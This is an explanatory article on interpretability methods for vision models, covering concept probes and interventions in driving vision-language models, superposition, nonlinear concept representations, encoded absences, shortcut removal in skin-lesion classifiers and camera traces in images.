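*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* combines probes with interventions to find out why models answer questions about images incorrectly. The researchers studied models small enough to run in a car, each made up of an image network followed by a language model. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that were identical except for one property, such as which of a truck's blinkers was lit. A probe trained on these images can't rely on the background, which is the same with and without the property.

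For each property, one study compared the accuracy of a probe on the activations from which the model produces its answer with the accuracy of the answer itself. The study calls the result a *perceptual failure* if both are low, and a *cognitive failure* if the probe succeeds but the model fails.

They also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model described a picture, to see whether the description changed as expected, for instance from a left blinker to a right one. The last column shows the number of successes among cases where the original description mentioned the property.

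| Model | Property | Probe | Model's answers | Description changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | Which blinker is lit | 100.0% | 100.0% | 36 of 47 |
| InternVL3.5 | Which blinker is lit | 99.9% | 50.0% | 26 of 31 |
| DriveFusionQA | Pedestrian's side of the road | 99.0% | 63.0% | 45 of 45 |
| DriveFusionQA | Number of pedestrians | 82.2% | 83.4% | 3 of 38 |
| Ovis2.5 | Pedestrian's walking direction | 64.9% | 50.0% | Did not work |

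These figures are for objects 5 or 10 metres away. Guessing gives 20% for the number of pedestrians and 50% for everything else.

InternVL3.5 failed on the blinkers although the information had reached the last layer, so a better image network would probably not help. Ovis2.5 failed on walking direction, where the probe did little better than guessing. Distance also caused perceptual failures. At 30 to 50 metres, probes detected even the presence of a pedestrian less reliably, and the loss began in the image network.

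The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it trains on hundreds of labelled examples of this task and the model gets none. A probe might also pick up a quirk of the simulator. The researchers addressed this by running the presence and counting probes on real street photographs. The probes detected pedestrians correctly in 82–98% of 168 photographs and counted them correctly in 62–90% of 52, depending on the model.

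The interventions are less conclusive than the success rates suggest. The researchers tried five step sizes for each picture and counted a success if any of them worked. They also report no comparison with random directions, though a change in a random direction would be unlikely to turn "left" into "right" and leave the rest of the description accurate.

A failed intervention can wrongly suggest that a model doesn't use a concept. In DriveFusionQA, a model adapted for driving, changing the activations along the direction for the number of pedestrians altered only 3 of 38 descriptions. The researchers suggest that the adaptation may have weakened this information's influence on the output, though they note that they did not search thoroughly for the best way to intervene. But the model correctly answered 83.4% of direct questions about the number of pedestrians, which it could hardly do without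 using the number. It may not use the number when describing a scene, or may use it in a form that the probe's direction doesn't capture.

In the opposite case, InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing when asked which blinker was lit, yet pushing its activations along the probe's direction usually changed the blinker in its description. Such failures may be partly due to word choice. A model spreads its probability over many near-synonyms and spellings, so the right answer can lose to a wrong one with fewer variants. In several cases, but not all, a simple classifier based on a handful of these related words recovered most of the missing accuracy.

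## Concepts not stored as a single direction

DriveFusionQA may store the number of pedestrians in a form that no single direction captures. CAVs depend on the assumption that concepts do lie along single directions, which researchers call the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its usual form, a layer's activations for an image are approximately a sum:

**z** ≈ *c*₁**w**₁ + *c*₂**w**₂ + … + *c*ₙ**w**ₙ

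Each **w** is the fixed direction of one concept, and each *c* is how strongly the image shows that concept. Sharkey and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims, that concepts combine by addition and that a more intense concept means a longer step in its direction. They also distinguish a weak version, in which some concepts are linear, from a strong version, in which all are. The success of linear probes supports the weak version, but studies have found the strong version false for some models.

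We have good reason to expect at least the weak version to hold. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a typical layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly encoded concept in one step. Concepts encoded in other ways take more steps to read.

A linear probe can succeed even if the hypothesis that a concept is stored as a single direction is false. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) distinguish this hypothesis from linear separability. Separability requires only a hyperplane that divides the activations of images with the concept from those of images without it. The hypothesis also requires that changing only the concept moves the activations along the same direction in every image. A probe's accuracy tests only separability, but adding a CAV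 to the activations, or reading a TCAV score as the effect of "more stripes", relies on the stricter condition.

### When the class means coincide

Suppose a layer has two activations, one for each of a car's blinkers, with +1 for lit and −1 for unlit. The concept is "signalling a turn", which is present when exactly one blinker is lit. (Both lit means hazard lights.)

| Left, *a* | Right, *b* | Signalling a turn | Product *ab* |
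|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | Yes | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | No | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | +1 |

If the four cases are equally common, the average activation is (0, 0) both with and without the concept, so the difference of means is zero and there is no CAV. Logistic regression also learns weights of zero and does no better than guessing. The best possible line classifies three of the four cases correctly. The activations still contain all the information needed to identify the concept, because the product *ab* separates the classes perfectly.

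The layer in this example satisfies the linear representation hypothesis perfectly for "left blinker lit" and "right blinker lit". Because these two features simply add, their four combinations form a parallelogram. The hypothesis therefore fails for "signalling a turn", which is true at two opposite corners, because no line can separate those corners from the other two. If the layer had a third activation equal to *ab*, the concept would be linear. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features.

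In one real example, researchers studied a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At first, they could recover the colour of the pieces only with nonlinear probes. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes worked when trained to detect whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. A piece is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if neither is true, so colour depends on the combination of two simpler facts.

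*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes how a classifier could separate animal classes without making stripes linearly separable. To classify tigers, lions, cows and zebras well, its last layer must place them so that hyperplanes can separate the classes. But training doesn't require a hyperplane with tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other. If tigers and zebras sit at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, a hyperplane can separate each class from the other three, but no hyperplane can separate the striped animals from the rest.

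### More concepts than dimensions

A concept can also have a direction of its own and still be hard to read, because other concepts' directions overlap with it. Suppose a layer with two activations stores three concepts, in directions 120 degrees apart:

**w**₁ = (1, 0), **w**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), **w**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The reading for the first concept is **w**₁ · **z**, which is 1 if only that concept is present. If the second is also present, the activations are **w**₁ + **w**₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and the reading drops to 0.5, even though the first concept is as strong as before. If only the second is present, the first one's reading is −0.5, which replacing negative numbers with zero would correct. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for an empty image, so no probe of any kind can tell the two apart.

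Storing more features than a layer has dimensions is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks trained to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When five features had to share two dimensions and were often active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Overlap does harm only when features are active together, so it does less harm when features are rarely active.

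Larger layers have much more room. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a lower limit on the overlap. Among *n* directions of length 1 in *d* dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, of at least

√[(*n* − *d*) / (*d*(*n* − 1))]

For three directions in two dimensions, this is 0.5, as in the example. For 10,000 concepts in the 2,048 averages of ResNet-50's last layer, it is about 0.02. Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 other concepts were active at full strength, each with an overlap of 0.02 and a random sign, they would typically shift a reading by 0.2.

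Shi, Li and colleagues warn that a low linear-probe score need not mean that a feature is absent. In their example, one activation stores two rare features as *f*₁ − *f*₂. The best linear estimate of *f*₁ explains only half of its variance, no matter how rare the features are. Setting negative values to zero recovers *f*₁ almost perfectly and fails only when both features are present. This limit applies to estimating a feature's value, but a concept probe compares its score with a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 would detect *f*₁ just as well as the nonlinear method. In the 120-degree example, a threshold of 0.25 correctly classifies all but one of the eight combinations of concepts, and no probe can decode the remaining one.

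Superposition is therefore a greater problem for interventions than for detection. A step of length 1 along **w**₁ lowers the readings of the other two concepts by 0.5 each, so any of the three may have caused a change in the output. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental overlap, where features share dimensions only because there are too few for each to have its own, from structural overlap, which reflects real relationships in the data.

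The small networks tended to put features that occurred together at right angles and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. When a network had too little room for a correlated pair, it could merge the two features and store only their sum. A probe for either feature would then detect both, and no choice of training images could fix that. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The possibility that it does is the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than a layer has dimensions.

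### Regions, varying directions and curves

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the CAV with a *concept activation region*, which can consist of several separate clusters. They start from a function κ(**z**, **z**′) that is large when two sets of activations are close together, and define the density of the concept at a point as

ρ(**z**) = mean⁺ κ(**z**, **z**⁺) − mean⁻ κ(**z**, **z**⁻)

The averages are over the images with the concept and the images without it. The natural choice of region is where ρ is positive, but in practice the boundary is found with a support vector machine that uses κ. In the blinker example, the region would be two patches, one around each "yes" corner. TCAR, which replaces the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

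TCAR scores correlated more closely than TCAV scores with the share of each class's images that people had labelled with the concept. For handwritten digits, the correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV. For birds, it was 0.86 for TCAR and 0.52 for TCAV. The comparison favours TCAR because TCAR is designed to measure how often a concept appears in a class. It does not test whether the model uses the concept, which is what a TCAV score is meant to measure.

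Gradient-based methods, such as the concept gradients of Bai and colleagues (2023), keep the idea of a direction but let it vary between images. The analyst fits a nonlinear probe *g* and uses its gradient at each image in place of the CAV. If *h* is the class score, the effect of the concept on it is

*S* = ∇*h* · ∇*g* / ‖∇*g*‖²

If *g* is linear, ∇*g* is the same everywhere and this is the usual sensitivity to a CAV, apart from scaling. For the blinkers, *g* = −*ab* works as a probe, and its gradient is (−*b*, −*a*). The gradient is (−1, −1) when both blinkers are lit, which means switching one off, and (1, 1) when neither is lit, which means switching one on. Both gradients are correct, but they average to zero, so no single direction could replace them.

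Some concepts need more than one dimension. For example, a layer might store an object's orientation, an angle θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. A probe for "upright" would read the first coordinate, which is 0.5 for a tilt of 60 degrees in either direction. A probe for "tilted left" would read the second coordinate. Both probes could be accurate without revealing the circle. Sharkey and colleagues report that later work has refuted an early form of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature had one dimension.

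The circle is also a simple example of a curved *manifold*, a set of points that looks flat only from close up. Turning an object from 0 to 60 degrees moves the activations from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87), a change of (−0.5, 0.87). Adding the same change again gives (0, 1.73), which is off the circle and matches no orientation. Turning the object to 120 degrees would instead move the activations to (−0.5, 0.87). *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites recent arguments for analysing such manifolds instead of individual directions.

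### How often vision models need more than one direction

For properties that come in degrees, one direction is usually enough. In *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They tried to rank images by age, crowd size, head pose, visual appeal and how recent a photograph looked, using both a linear probe and a small neural network. In nine of eleven tests, the neural network's average rank correlation with the true order was at most 0.04 higher than the linear probe's.

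The exceptions were turning the head to the side (correlations of 0.43 for the linear probe and 0.60 for the neural network) and tilting it towards a shoulder (0.22 and 0.33). The heads turned by at most 75 degrees either way, and over that range sin θ alone would rank them perfectly, so the circular nature of angles does not explain the low correlations. Fine-tuning the encoders raised the correlations to 0.97 and 0.86. Much of the information was therefore either missing from the original encoders' output or too hard for even the neural network to extract. Results also varied widely between encoders. For turned heads, a linear probe reached 0.80 on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, but only 0.12 on one version of CLIP.

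A single direction is much less reliable when the same concept appears in very different kinds of image. Sonthalia and colleagues (2026) tested whether 46 encoders represent the change from two to three in the same way for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and computer-drawn spheres. They also tested nine other changes, such as clean to dirty in kitchens, carpets, pools and rooms. For each kind of image, they paired similar pictures from before and after the change and computed the difference in activations for each pair. They then measured how well each difference matched the average of the others from the same kind of image, or the average from another kind.

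The differences agreed better than a random baseline in 99.1% of 2,530 tests within one kind of image, but in 52.2% of 13,984 tests between kinds. The rate between kinds was 99.3% for dog to horse and 94.6% for young to old, but 46.9% for two to three and 18.3% for dry to wet. The researchers suggest that a dog's shape looks much the same in a photograph and a sketch, while three fingers and the digit 3 have nothing visible in common.

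Passing the test does not mean the directions are close. In the CLIP model shown in detail, two to three passed for every pair of image types. But the differences for spheres had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with their own direction and only 0.29 with the direction for dots. Individual differences are noisy, so even a shared direction would score only about 0.72. Dividing 0.29 by 0.72 gives a similarity of roughly 0.4 between the two average directions, or an angle of about 66 degrees.

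The average of the paired differences also equals the difference of means, however the pictures are paired, so it includes anything else that changes along with the concept. For fingers, the direction might represent an extra raised finger rather than the number three. In that case the network has four separate concepts rather than one concept stored in four places, and "three" exists only in the analyst's labels. An analyst who pooled all four kinds of image could probably still fit an accurate linear probe, because in a large enough space one set of weights can combine several directions. The probe's accuracy would then hide the lack of a common direction for "three".

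Encoders with more consistent directions within each kind of image also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds. CLIP and similar encoders did better than networks trained only on class labels. The problem may therefore shrink as encoders improve, but the evidence is only a correlation across existing models.

### Relations between parts of an image

The clearest evidence for a nonlinear code in vision models concerns a relation. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether a probe could tell from the activations of two image patches, **x** and **y**, whether they belonged to the same object. Their linear probe applies the same weights to both patches and adds the results. If a layer marked one object with +1 and another with −1, "same object" would be the opposite of "exactly one is +1",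 and a sum could not detect it. Their quadratic probe multiplies instead:

score = **x**ᵀ*W***y** + *b*

On DINOv2-Large it was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". It did much better than the linear probe from the middle layers onward. Its best accuracy on other models was 84.2% for a transformer trained on class labels, 82.9% for CLIP and only 76.3% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

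The quadratic probe's extra weights do not explain its advantage over the linear probe, although extra weights often do help a more flexible probe win. A restricted version with one weight per activation, like the linear probe, also beat the linear one. A better objection is that patches of the same object tend to be close together and similar in content. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) notes that object size, distance between patches and object class are correlated in natural images, so it corrects for them and repeats the test with other nonlinear probes.

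Some evidence also suggests that the network uses the relation. Li and colleagues took the part of the activations that their probe reads and shuffled it among an image's patches. A standard score for outlining individual objects then fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They don't claim to have established a causal link, and shuffling some other part of the activations might also have lowered the score.

### Whether a stronger probe finds a concept or computes it

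Results like these are the main argument for using stronger probes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that a linear probe fails on a concept the network encodes nonlinearly, just as it fails on one the network never learned. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) argues more broadly that assuming linearity can give only a partial understanding of nonlinear networks.

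However, a stronger probe can compute a concept that the network itself does not compute. Sharkey and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures the mutual information between the activations and the concept, which is all the information the activations contain about it, in any form. Because layers can't add information about the image, such a probe would detect stripes at least as well from the raw pixels as from any layer, whether or not the network had been trained.

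Concept activation regions show how this can happen with a much weaker probe. In a late layer, images tend to cluster by class, and Crabbé and van der Schaar chose concepts closely tied to the classes, such as "contains a loop" for digits. A region can detect loops accurately by covering only the clusters for 0, 6, 8 and 9, even if the layer represents only which digit is shown. The training labels supply the knowledge that an 8 has loops. Their regions outperformed linear probes most in the deepest layers, as one would expect if this were happening, though they take the result as evidence that those layers encode the concepts well.

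There are 16 ways to label the tigers, lions, cows and zebras at the corners of a square "yes" or "no". A region can fit all 16, while a line can fit 14, all except the two that group opposite corners together. A region that fits the striped animals is therefore no evidence that stripes are special, because a region can fit any grouping of the four classes.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this flexibility for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

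As a control task for images, an analyst could assign "yes" or "no" at random to each ImageNet class and test the probe on new photographs from the same classes. Suppose a neural network probe scores 95% on stripes and 90% on the control task, while a linear probe scores 88% and 60%. The neural network is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points against the linear probe's 28, so its success on stripes is weaker evidence that the layer encodes stripes. Shuffling the labels of individual photographs instead would show whether the probe beats chance, but not whether it has memorised a list of classes.

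Linear probes are not automatically selective. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 averages, more than the 1,000 classes the network is trained to distinguish. If the network placed all photographs of the same class close together, a linear probe could fit any assignment of labels to the classes and still do well on new photographs.

Pimentel and colleagues objected in 2020 that a probe gets all its information about the input from the activations, so anything it extracts must already have been there. An analyst who wants to know what a layer contains should therefore use the most accurate probe available. A good score on a control task also shows only that a probe could have memorised the answer, not that it did so on the real task.

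A probe's prediction of a concept can depend on both the model's activations and what the probe learned from its training labels. For example, the activations may reveal that a photograph shows a zebra, while the training labels may supply the fact that zebras count as striped. The most accurate probe combines the two, and its score doesn't show how much each contributed. Testing on classes left out of the training set helps to separate them, because a probe that has only learned a list of striped animals will not recognise a striped shirt.

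Interventions also can't settle whether a concept is stored as a single direction if the analyst can choose a complicated enough code. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examines a method that translates activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swaps a variable's value between two inputs, translates back and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With nonlinear translations, the method gave near-perfect results at every stage of training. With linear ones, the results followed the network's accuracy more closely. This seems to favour the linear hypothesis, though the researchers say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even the linear translations sometimes scored higher than the network, so they too may have learned part of the task.

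A more practical standard is to limit the probe to operations that the network's next layer can perform. This justifies a linear probe for most concepts, because the next layer starts with weighted sums. It also justifies the quadratic probe for pairs of patches, because a transformer's attention step multiplies their activations together in the same way to decide how much each patch draws on the others. In two examples from the middle layers of DINOv2, Li and colleagues found only modest correlations (0.16 and 0.20) between attention and their probe's score, but attention serves many other purposes. If only a larger neural network can decode a concept, the next layer probably can't extract it in one step either, and the analyst should check whether it becomes easier to decode in later layers.

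## Concepts whose absence matters

When features share dimensions, one concept can accidentally lower the reading for another. A network can also learn to use this effect, so that a concept's absence counts as evidence. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Irish setter, which a classifier can recognise partly by its snout and feet and partly by the absence of features typical of a similar breed, such as the Sussex spaniel.

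They call this an *encoded absence*. A unit with activation *z* encodes the absence of a concept in an image **x** if adding the concept lowers the activation:

*z*(**x** with the concept) < *z*(**x** without it)

A unit doesn't qualify if adding a spaniel to the image would leave its activation unchanged. The definition also applies to one image at a time, so a concept may suppress a unit in some images but not in others.

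### A negative weight and something to suppress

Suppose one layer has a unit *f* that detects red fur and a unit *s* that detects spaniel snouts. A unit in the next layer could combine them as

*z* = max(0, 2*f* − 3*s*)

With red fur and no spaniel snout (*f* = 1, *s* = 0), the activation is 2. With both fur and snout, the sum is −1, so the activation is 0. The negative weight on the snout matters only because the fur term is positive. Without that term, *z* would be 0 whether or not the image showed a spaniel. The positive part can also come from a constant or from an average over the previous layer. When it comes from fur, the unit detects "red fur and no spaniel snout", not the absence alone.

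Some neurons in animals work in a similar way. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded neurons in macaque visual cortex, then trained networks to predict each neuron's response to new images. Many neurons fired steadily even when the animal saw a plain grey screen. One kind of feature raised their firing rate and another specific kind lowered it. The steady firing corresponds to the fur term, since a neuron that is silent at rest can't fire any less.

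### A network that looks for a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 20,000 tiny synthetic pictures to watch it learn an encoded absence. Each picture had 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue and purple, and half of the pictures also had one green pixel. The network had one output for "green" and another for "no green".

The first layer examines each pixel separately and has two units. After training, one responded to green and the other to red and blue. The second layer gives the "no green" output a positive weight on the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight on the green one. With *R* for the number of red or blue pixels, *G* for the number of green ones, and round numbers in place of the learned weights, the output is roughly

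"no green" = *R* − 15*G*

A picture with ten coloured pixels, none of them green, scores 10, and adding a green pixel lowers the score to −5. In the trained network, adding a green pixel to pictures without one lowered the average output from 0.22 to −0.11.

The "green" output had the same weights with the signs reversed, roughly 15*G* − *R*, so it encoded the absence of red pixels even though they carry no information about the class. This is probably because the network has no constant terms. Its "green" output can fall below zero only by subtracting something, and every picture contains coloured pixels to subtract. A concept can therefore suppress a class score without helping to distinguish the classes.

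Standard explanation methods do not show the role of green in the "no green" output. An attribution method, which makes a heatmap of how much each pixel contributes to a score, highlights red and blue pixels in a picture from the "no green" class because the picture has no green pixels. Feature visualisation, which searches for the input that activates a unit most, also returns red and blue.

Hesse and colleagues slightly change attribution and feature visualisation. *Non-target attribution* computes the heatmap for a class on images from other classes. When applied to a picture with a green pixel, it shows that the pixel counts as evidence against the class "no green". *Feature visualisation through minimisation* searches for the input that activates a unit least, which in this example is green.

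### Suppression in ImageNet classifiers

Hesse and colleagues looked for suppression in three networks trained on ImageNet photographs. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. The patch was either a random piece of a photograph or one of the pieces that had activated the unit most or least. The table gives the average activation over all units and images.

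| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches cut the average by 68% in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50, while random patches cut it by about 10%. A patch this size covers less than 5% of a standard 224 by 224 photograph, so hiding what was in the corner can't explain such a large drop. The figures for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, are harder to interpret because they are based on the lowest value among an image's tokens. Almost any new content tends to lower that minimum, and even the most activating patches lowered it.

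Compared with random patches, the least activating ones had a statistically significant effect on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. But they chose each patch because it gave the unit an unusually low activation, so it would be expected to have more effect than a random one. The size of the drop in activation is more informative than the number of units affected.

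Some of the drop may also have no effect on the output. The averages include negative values, which VGG19 replaces with zero in the next step. If a patch pushes the activations at its location far below zero, the average falls sharply, but later layers receive the same zeros as for a patch that the unit does not respond to.

Another test on ResNet-50 measured how suppressing a unit affects predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, the researchers found the unit that contributed most to the answer and pasted that unit's eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, a patch that suppresses a unit for one dog breed may show another breed, which adds evidence for a different class. When the researchers prevented every unit's activation from rising above its original value, the rates fell to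 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, but it doesn't explain most of the 84%. The researchers note that they targeted only one unit per image, so the total effect of suppression could be larger.

Pasting a patch only approximates adding a concept, because the patch also covers part of the picture and creates unnatural edges. Random patches control for the edges, but a least activating patch may contain more than the concept an analyst sees in it. In a skin-lesion network with a known suppressing concept, inserting the concept lowered the average output by 0.67, while pasting the least activating patches lowered it by 0.92.

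### What a drop in one unit can mean

Hesse and colleagues inspected units that were important for particular classes and found that the patches suppressing them often came from similar classes. For example, pictures of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed a unit that supports "Border Collie". Such suppression could plausibly help separate breeds, but the evidence is a few examples. The researchers chose three of the eight least activating patches by hand for each illustration, and the full sets for two of the units showed several different concepts.

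A drop may also have no function. In a crowded layer, directions overlap, so almost any concept will raise the activation of some units and lower that of others. An accidental drop of this kind still meets the definition of an encoded absence, which sets no minimum size and doesn't require the drop to benefit the network.

Hesse and colleagues extend their definition from single units to arbitrary directions, since concepts need not align with units. But whether a direction encodes presence or absence then depends on which way it points. If adding stripes raises the activation along **v**, it lowers the activation along −**v** by the same amount, so every direction that encodes the presence of stripes has an opposite that encodes their absence. The sign matters for a single unit because the network usually discards negative values, but for a CAV it matters whether a step towards the concept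 raises or lowers the class score.

### Why "NOT" labels do not predict suppression

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) had already described units in terms of missing concepts. They extended Network Dissection by combining its concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and described one unit in a scene classifier as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their method searches for the combination of concepts that best overlaps the regions where the unit is most active, but it doesn't test whether blue suppresses the unit.

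Suppose a unit is highly active on 100 pixels and annotators marked 300 pixels as water, with 90 pixels in both groups. The intersection over union for "water" is 90 / 310 = 0.29. Now suppose half of the water is blue, but only 5 of the 90 shared pixels are. The score for "water AND NOT blue" is higher, at 85 / 165 = 0.52. This score is the same whether blue water pushes the unit's activation far below zero or leaves it just under the threshold.

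Hesse and colleagues tested labels containing NOT by pasting patches that showed the concept after NOT into images. VGG19 units with such labels averaged an activation of 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones. In ResNet-50, the average was 0.15 with both kinds of patch.

This test may be somewhat unfair to labels such as "water AND NOT blue", because a blue patch in the corner doesn't change the colour of the water. Mu and Andreas recoloured the water in a picture of a swimming hole, and several networks changed their answer to "grotto". But that result doesn't establish suppression either, because the edit also removed the non-blue water that activated the unit. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof.

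Looking only at the highest activations is a more general weakness. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found that these activations account for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that lower activations often come from very different inputs.

### Removing half of a shortcut

When a network encodes the absence of a concept, a dangerous shortcut can remain after engineers believe they have removed it. In a well-known collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues strengthened this link by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A network can exploit the link by letting the patch raise the "benign" score or lower the "malignant" score.

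The usual remedy penalises the network during training whenever the patch's pixels contribute to the score for the correct class. Only benign training images had patches, so this penalty discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign" but did not penalise the patch's effect on the "malignant" score. The researchers' fix uses non-target attribution to penalise that effect too. The table shows accuracy on new images, averaged over five training runs.

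| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on presence | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Testing only images without patches hides a failure of the usual remedy. The remedy raises average accuracy on those images from 51% to 77%, close to the 81% of a network trained without any patches. But when a patch is placed next to malignant lesions, the network classifies them as benign 83% of the time.

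With both penalties, average accuracy on patch-free images reaches 81%, but adding a patch still cuts the detection of malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last column). The strategy therefore reduced the reliance on absence without eliminating it, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that it removes the bias. The extra penalty also helped less in a vision transformer. When the link between patch and diagnosis was reversed, the transformer's average accuracy was 16% with no penalty, 56% with the usual one and 60% with both.

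### Testing a suppressing concept with a CAV

A linear probe can decode a concept just as easily when a model encodes the concept's absence. For example, if some units become less active when a patch is present, the probe can give them negative weights. Problems arise when an analyst uses the concept activation vector (CAV) to find out which concepts affect a class.

In the skin-lesion network trained with the usual remedy, an analyst who tests "colourful patch" against "benign" may find little sensitivity, because training penalised it. Testing the same CAV against "malignant" should give negative sensitivities and a TCAV score near 0. This is a prediction, because Hesse and colleagues used heatmaps instead of CAVs. The test is possible even though no malignant training image contains a patch, because the images that define the CAV can come from anywhere.

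But someone has to think of testing the patch against the malignant class, and an analyst who lists what appears in malignant images will not include it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) automate the list by cutting up a class's own images and grouping similar pieces, which also leaves out concepts that lower the model's score for that class. They also define a concept as important to a class if its *presence* is necessary for the correct prediction.

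A better list for a class would include concepts from the classes it is easily confused with. Kim and colleagues did this in their study of diabetic retinopathy, where they tested aneurysms typical of a higher grade against grade 1, the mildest form of the disease. A doctor would count these aneurysms as evidence against grade 1, but their TCAV score for it was relatively high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the test showed that the aneurysms did not suppress grade 1 as they should have, which a list of grade 1 signs would have missed. Testing every concept against every class is less practical, since Broden's 1,197 concepts and ImageNet's 1,000 classes make about 1.2 million pairs.

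A low TCAV score alone does not establish suppression. A consistently negative effect scores 0 even if it is tiny, though Wenkmann and Garreau describe a low score as a sign of a strong negative effect. A noisy CAV can also produce a false negative. In Pahde and colleagues' VGG16 example, noise in a support vector machine's CAV for "wing" made the overall sensitivity negative when it should have been positive.

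The score can also be 0 when a small step has no effect, because it counts only images with a positive sensitivity. Suppose an analyst studies the green-pixel network at the point just before it replaces negative values with zero. In a picture without green, the green unit may be at −1. A tiny step towards "green" leaves it below zero, so the output doesn't change and the derivative is 0, although a real green pixel would lower the "no green" score sharply. A step large enough to bring the unit above zero would reveal this effect. The analyst could also reveal it by adding the concept to images of the class and comparing the drop in the class score with the drop from adding random patches.

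## Signals people cannot see

People can see the colourful patches in the skin-lesion photographs, but a network can also respond to information that people cannot see. The best-studied examples are the marks that cameras and file formats leave in the pixels. Broden's list of concepts does not include properties like "saved at JPEG quality 75".

### How a photograph picks up its traces

In most digital cameras, each point on the sensor records only red, green or blue, and software fills in the two missing colours from neighbouring points. This leaves a faint repeating pattern that differs between camera models, as Verdoliva (2020) explains in *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*. The sensor also adds noise. Bammey, Nikoukhah and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools*, give its variance at a pixel as

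σ² = *A* + *Bu*

where *u* is the brightness the pixel would have without noise, and *A* and *B* are constants. The noise level often changes with the ISO setting, which controls the sensor's sensitivity to light, according to *Wavelet based inpainting detection* (2024).

JPEG compression then divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size. With a step of 10, a strength of 23 becomes 20 and a strength of 4 becomes 0. Fine patterns tend to be weak, so many disappear, and neighbouring blocks no longer join smoothly. Lower quality settings use larger steps.

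Sharpening exaggerates the difference between an image *I* and a blurred copy of it:

sharp(*I*) = α*I* + (1 − α) blur(*I*)

When brightness jumps from 100 to 200 at an edge, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives a blurred copy in which the last dark pixel is 133 and the first bright pixel is 167. Sharpening with α = 2 then changes the original values of these pixels from 100 and 200 to 67 and 233, which gives the edge a dark rim and a bright rim. Resizing also leaves marks. For example, enlarging a picture fills the gaps with averages of nearby pixels, which vary less than real detail would.

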